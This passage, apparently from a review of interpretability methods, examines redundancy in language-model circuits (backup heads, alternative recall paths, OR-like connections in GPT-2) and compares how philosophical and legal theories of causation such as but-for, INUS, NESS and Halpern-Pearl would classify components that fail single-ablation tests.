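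But the two routes are not always separate. Hochman and colleagues joined the early part of the first path to the late part of the alternative, which corresponds to A followed by D. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Separate routes would not allow this, but the following arrangement would:

(A OR C) AND (B OR D)

Here the model has two ways to perform each step and needs at least one way to work for each step. In either arrangement, all four parts fail both single-part tests, so only tests on combinations of parts can distinguish the two arrangements. The experiment did not include the reverse hybrid, C followed by B, so it does not establish the second formula.

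The last step on a path was often not enough by itself. When all later layers received only the final representation from the first path, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. Many paths also depended on their earlier layers sending information about the person to later words in the prompt.

The greedy search may have missed other paths, so the figures are a lower limit on redundancy. The experiments do not show that the model uses the alternative paths in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues suggest that these paths could be remnants of training. The depth of the paths depended partly on the method. In Llama, the average endpoint moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 when the skipped layers were filled with the name's own earlier representation instead of information about another person.

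### When two sufficient circuits do not form an OR gate

Two circuits can each be sufficient without being able to replace each other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits that shared as few edges as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each had 100% accuracy when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits.

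If these circuits formed an OR gate, the model should have stayed accurate after losing either one. Instead, accuracy was 46.2% with one removed and 45.8% with the other removed, close to chance for a choice between two names. If adding edges never does harm, each circuit must need some of the 96 edges they share, because a blocking set has to overlap with every sufficient set. If adding edges can do harm, the rest of the network may instead be interfering with the remaining circuit. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

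Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that such circuits coexist in normal operation rather than acting as backups that respond to damage. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the network switched off, which shows that the circuit can produce the answer, not that the intact model uses it. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find other successful circuits after deleting any one of those edges. This is better evidence of redundancy, at least for the individual edges.

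Some behaviors show less redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is animate. In every model tested, removing the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered performance to less than a tenth of its normal level on the paper's scale, while removing other sets of 20 did not do comparable damage. Searching the remaining edges again revealed no strong backup circuit. The 20 edges therefore act as a blocking set, but removing them together does not show which ones are individually necessary.

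## What the disagreement means for calling a component a cause or a feature

When a component passes one test and fails the other, researchers have to decide whether to call it a cause of the behavior. Philosophers and legal scholars face the same decision about fires, poisonings and accidents. Most of their accounts of causation lead to the same conclusion about an AND gate but to different conclusions about an OR gate.

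### Two rocks and one bottle

The simplest account of causation is the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Noising a component applies this test to a neural network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the test to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis and argues that interpretability researchers rely on it without allowing for its known faults.

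The best-known problem with the but-for test arises when Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, and the same is true of Billy's, so by this test neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more causes operate together and each is enough to produce the effect, as in an OR gate with both inputs on.

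In preemption, only one of the potential causes produces the effect. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, which Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered. The but-for test again rules out both throws, but most people would say that only Suzy broke the bottle.

A table that lists only who threw and whether the bottle broke is the same for overdetermination and preemption. To distinguish them, we need to know whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. In a network, overdetermination corresponds to active redundancy and preemption to dormant redundancy. Mueller classes the backup heads of GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect as preemption. The match is imperfect because those backups already contribute a little in the intact model and make up for only part of the loss.

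### Mackie's INUS conditions

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) starts with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

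In symbols, the fire occurs when (A AND X) OR Y is true, where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that this route to a fire needs, and Y covers all the other routes. A strict INUS condition requires both an X and a Y, so the inputs to a two-input AND or OR gate do not qualify, because A AND B has no Y and A OR B has no X. Every component of (A AND B) OR (C AND D) is an INUS condition.

Mackie therefore uses a broader category, "at least an INUS condition", which includes the inputs to both simple AND gates and simple OR gates. In a circuit, this category contains every component that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

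Mackie adds that for A to have caused a particular event, A and X must have been present and every alternative route without A absent. With both inputs on, A and B each meet this requirement in an AND gate, but neither does in an OR gate, because the other input is an alternative route that is present. Mackie accepts this result, using the example of two bullets that pass through a man's heart at once. We would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused his death, though Mackie leaves us free to adopt a rule that counts both as causes.

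The account handles preemption better. Suppose a man is about to have a fatal stroke, but a heart attack kills him first. The heart attack removed something the stroke needed, so the alternative route to death was never complete and the heart attack was the cause. *Mackie Remixed* (2007) argues that this is the best available treatment of preemption, but proposes drastically revising the account to solve other problems.

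### The NESS test

Courts must decide cases of overdetermination, because otherwise two people who each start a fire could both escape liability for the house that burns down. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, defend a test that Wright named NESS in 1985 and that builds on earlier work by the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that were all actually present. Unlike Mackie's account of particular events, the test does not require other sufficient sets to be absent.

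A and B are both causes in either gate because each is a necessary member of a sufficient set. In A AND B, that set is {A, B}, while in A OR B, {A} and {B} are separate sufficient sets.

The test also distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. If two fires merge and destroy a house, each belongs to a complete sufficient set. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the second fire's set is incomplete, because that set requires the house to be still standing when the second fire arrives.

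Wright and Puppe also apply the test to votes. Suppose three people vote for a measure that needs two votes. No single vote is necessary or sufficient, because any two votes are enough and one is not. But each vote forms a sufficient set with either of the others, so all three are causes. The NESS test identifies every component of a majority rule, while noising and denoising both miss them.

### The Halpern-Pearl approach

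In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define causes with structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. Their main idea is that an effect may depend on its cause only under some contingency, meaning a change to other variables. In an OR gate with both inputs on, removing input A doesn't change the output. Under the contingency that input B is off, removing A turns the output off and restoring A turns it back on, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. In an AND gate with both inputs on, removing either one turns the output off, so both pass the ordinary but-for test without any contingency.

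This resembles removing the backup heads before testing the name movers. But if every contingency were allowed, Billy's late rock would wrongly count as a cause, because the bottle's shattering would depend on it if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern and Pearl therefore restrict the contingencies to those that don't interfere with the process that actually produced the effect.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced these restrictions with a simpler one, under which we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. For the bottle example, Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we remove Suzy's throw and hold Billy's rock at "does not hit", the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks, whichever other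 variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they noised single heads of GPT-2 small and froze the others. Under Halpern's definition, the large drops from noising the name movers are evidence that these heads helped cause the answer. The small effect of removing them when later heads can respond is not evidence against this.

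If both inputs to an OR gate, A and B, are active, removing A while freezing B doesn't change the output, because B stays on. The output turns off only if we remove both inputs. Under Halpern's definition, the pair is therefore the cause, and each input is "part of a cause". In an AND gate, each input is a cause by itself.

*What caused what?* (2017) objects that Halpern's account arguably reverses the logic of the two gates. It instead calls the pair the cause in an AND gate and either single input the cause in an OR gate. The difference follows from the duality between blocking sets and sufficient sets. If no component feeds into another, Halpern's causes are the minimal blocking sets, while the verdicts of *What caused what?* on these two gates match the minimal sufficient sets. For a monotone behavior, any component in a minimal set of one kind is also in a minimal set of the other kind.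 So the two accounts group A and B differently but agree that both are involved.

With both inputs on, the accounts give these causes:

| Account | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A and B separately | neither |
| Mackie | A and B separately | neither |
| NESS | A and B separately | A and B separately |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | A and B separately | A and B separately |
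| Halpern | A and B separately | the pair |
| *What caused what?* | the pair | either A or B |

### Contributions of unequal size

The accounts also differ when one contributor is larger than another. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Julie's dose is necessary and sufficient for his death. The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count Jane as a cause, but Halpern's later definition does not.

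Dyrkolbotn writes that the NESS test also excludes Jane, but the test's two main defenders disagree about such cases. Wright would describe Julie's contribution as "at least half a dose", which Jane's half completes, so Jane is a cause. Puppe applies the test to the doses each person actually gave, so Jane is not a cause.

The verdict also depends on what Julie could have done instead. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Halpern's definition makes Jane part of a cause, because Bob would have survived if Jane had given nothing and Julie only half. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

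In patching experiments, a component's test results also depend on the replacement values. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 2, and heads A and B supply 1 and 2 units on the clean prompt. If both supply 0 on the corrupted prompt, the neuron fires only when B is clean, so A fails both tests. If B instead supplies 1 unit on the corrupted prompt, the neuron fires whenever either head is clean, so A becomes an input to an OR gate even though its clean output is the same.

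### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined two measures that turn necessity and sufficiency into probabilities. They apply to a whole population of cases, which for a language model could be a large set of prompts:

probability of necessity = chance that the behavior would disappear if A were turned off, among cases where A is on and the behavior is present

probability of sufficiency = chance that the behavior would appear if A were turned on, among cases where A is off and the behavior is absent

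Suppose that B is on with probability q, independently of A, and that changing A does not change B. For an AND gate:

1. If A is on and the behavior is present, B must be on. Turning A off always removes the behavior, so the probability of necessity is 1.
2. If A is off, the behavior is absent whatever B does, so B is still on with probability q. Turning A on works only in those cases, so the probability of sufficiency is q.

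For an OR gate:

1. If A is on, the behavior is present whatever B does. Turning A off removes it only if B is off, so the probability of necessity is 1 − q.
2. If A is off and the behavior is absent, B must be off. Turning A on always produces the behavior, so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

| q | AND: necessity | AND: sufficiency | OR: necessity | OR: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
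| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Whether A comes close to passing both tests therefore depends on how often B is present. A does so in an AND gate when B is common and in an OR gate when B is rare. If B is present with probability q, the chance that A alone decides the outcome is q for an AND gate and 1 − q for an OR gate.

B is not independent of A in a typical patching experiment, because the clean prompt turns both on and the corrupted prompt turns both off. We can allow for this by using two probabilities: q₁ for B being on when A is on, and q₀ for B being on when A is off. The same reasoning then gives:

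| Gate | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | q₀ |
| A OR B | 1 − q₁ | 1 |

With q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, an AND input scores 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency, while an OR input scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, as in the original truth tables. If the corrupted prompt leaves B on, then q₀ = 1 and an AND input scores 1 on both measures. The city path in the Dallas question scores this way when the corrupted prompt changes only the city.

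The tests therefore disagree completely partly because of the paired prompts. On ordinary text, where B varies separately from A, a component could be necessary in most cases and sufficient in many. To learn how the component usually behaves, a researcher would have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from such text.

### Removing components and injecting them

In Mueller's example of a missed cause, two neurons both excite a third. Either one can push the third neuron close to its maximum activity, so the other adds little. Removing one barely changes the third neuron's activity, and a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Mueller infers that standard ablation methods probably miss many more components than researchers expect.

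Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a faster search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the search would systematically miss components that encode the more redundant kinds.

Preemption is easier to handle because a researcher who has found the first cause can remove it and see what takes over. Mueller writes that simple ablation will find the first cause, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely or the researcher freezes the backup. If the backup restores the whole effect, ablating the first cause leaves the output unchanged.

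The proposed remedy is to remove a component when it is active, inject a high activation when it is not, and keep the component if either change has the expected effect. This extends noising and denoising to prompts without a matched partner and finds every input to a simple AND or OR gate.

Testing each component separately for both necessity and sufficiency would still miss the components in a majority vote or in (A AND B) OR (C AND D), because each one fails both tests. Mueller therefore also recommends testing combinations of components, with greedy searches when there are too many to test, and checking the methods on toy models with known overdetermination. Injecting a strong enough activation may also produce an effect that the component never has in normal operation.

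### The reply that networks are continuous

One reply is that these puzzles concern events that either happen or do not, while effects in a neural network vary by degree. Similarly, in Lewis's later theory of causation, a cause can influence how an event happens, not only whether it happens. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks together scatter the glass differently than one rock would, each throw influenced the result.

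Mueller answers that a graded measure does not remove the problem. When several components push a neuron to similar values, removing one has only a small effect, which is easy to overlook. Researchers also usually set a minimum effect size and discard components below it, which turns the graded results back into a list of causes and non-causes.

Wright and Puppe make a different objection to the same strategy in law, which is that adding details to the description of a harm could make anything a cause of it. If we describe a loss as the destruction of a house with one exact pattern of debris, both fires become necessary for it. If we describe an injury as "the injury of a person wearing a hat", the hat becomes necessary too. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they score any change in the model's full set of output probabilities, because a component can then appear necessary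 without affecting the behavior they want to explain.

### Whether large language models show overdetermination

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. There was good evidence of preemption and of redundancy in general. But when several components support the same output, their effects often add up, so ablation can detect each component's effect.

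In later work that comes closer to a demonstration, Chen and colleagues tested the connections they had labeled OR in GPT-2 small. Removing one of a pair did almost nothing, while removing both eliminated the effect. Removing a connection changes only what the receiving component gets, so the component sending the other signal cannot respond to the loss. That signal must already have been strong enough to produce the effect alone, which points to overdetermination rather than preemption. However, the result is an average over many connections, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

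Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths in larger models that can each produce the same fact, but these paths may not both be active when the model answers normally. A full demonstration would need to show that two components are both active in the intact model, that either is enough without the other, and that neither changes its output when the other is missing.

### Three rules for functional features

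Researchers who call a component a functional feature of a behavior mean that it has a role in producing it. They could require that removing the component hurts the behavior, that restoring it helps, or that it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The three rules select different components:

| Arrangement | Removal must hurt | Restoration must help | Member of some minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
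| A AND B | A, B | none | A, B |
| A OR B | none | A, B | A, B |
| at least 2 of A, B, C | none | none | A, B, C |
| A AND (B OR C) | A | none | A, B, C |

The removal rule is best for predicting what a deletion will do. An engineer who plans to prune one head needs to know how the model performs without it, including how all the later components respond to the change. Noising the head with the same replacement value that pruning will use measures this directly. If the model performs well without the head, the engineer can prune it even if it normally helps to produce the answer.

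Predictions about deleting single components can't be combined to predict the effect of deleting several at once. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups each look dispensable when removed separately, but deleting both groups would halve the model's preference for the right name.

The restoration rule suits researchers who want to produce a behavior where it is absent. Either input to an OR gate is enough, so they need to control only one. The rule also excludes components that need help the target prompt does not supply to produce the behavior.

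However, controlling a behavior can also mean suppressing it, and the restoration rule is a poor guide to which components to turn off. Turning off one input to an OR gate leaves the behavior intact. Suppression requires turning off a blocking set, which in an AND gate can be a single component that the restoration rule leaves out. The rule can also favor late components, such as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, because their saved outputs already contain the results of earlier steps.

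Of the three rules, the membership rule best describes a whole mechanism and gives the strongest grounds for saying that a component is part of it. It includes the inputs to both AND gates and OR gates, and it agrees with the NESS test when all the components are active. The two single-component tests then add information about each component's role.

The main difficulty is the search, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of components. The list also doesn't show how the components combine, since A AND B and A OR B both give the same list, A and B, so researchers have to report the sets as well as their members.

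Membership can also be too broad or too narrow. It includes a dormant backup, because the backup could support the behavior if the primary head failed. The NESS test and Halpern's definition would both exclude that backup as a cause of the answer in the intact run. But the rule excludes heads that only suppress the right answer, though Wang and colleagues count such heads as part of the IOI circuit.

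A rule based only on the final output can also miss components that explain how an intermediate step works. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence does not always carry through a chain, so a component can strongly affect the next step but have little or no effect on the output.

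An earlier study had found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit ran from features for individual numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also included a feature for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues a list. Mueller suggests using more varied prompts to filter out such features.
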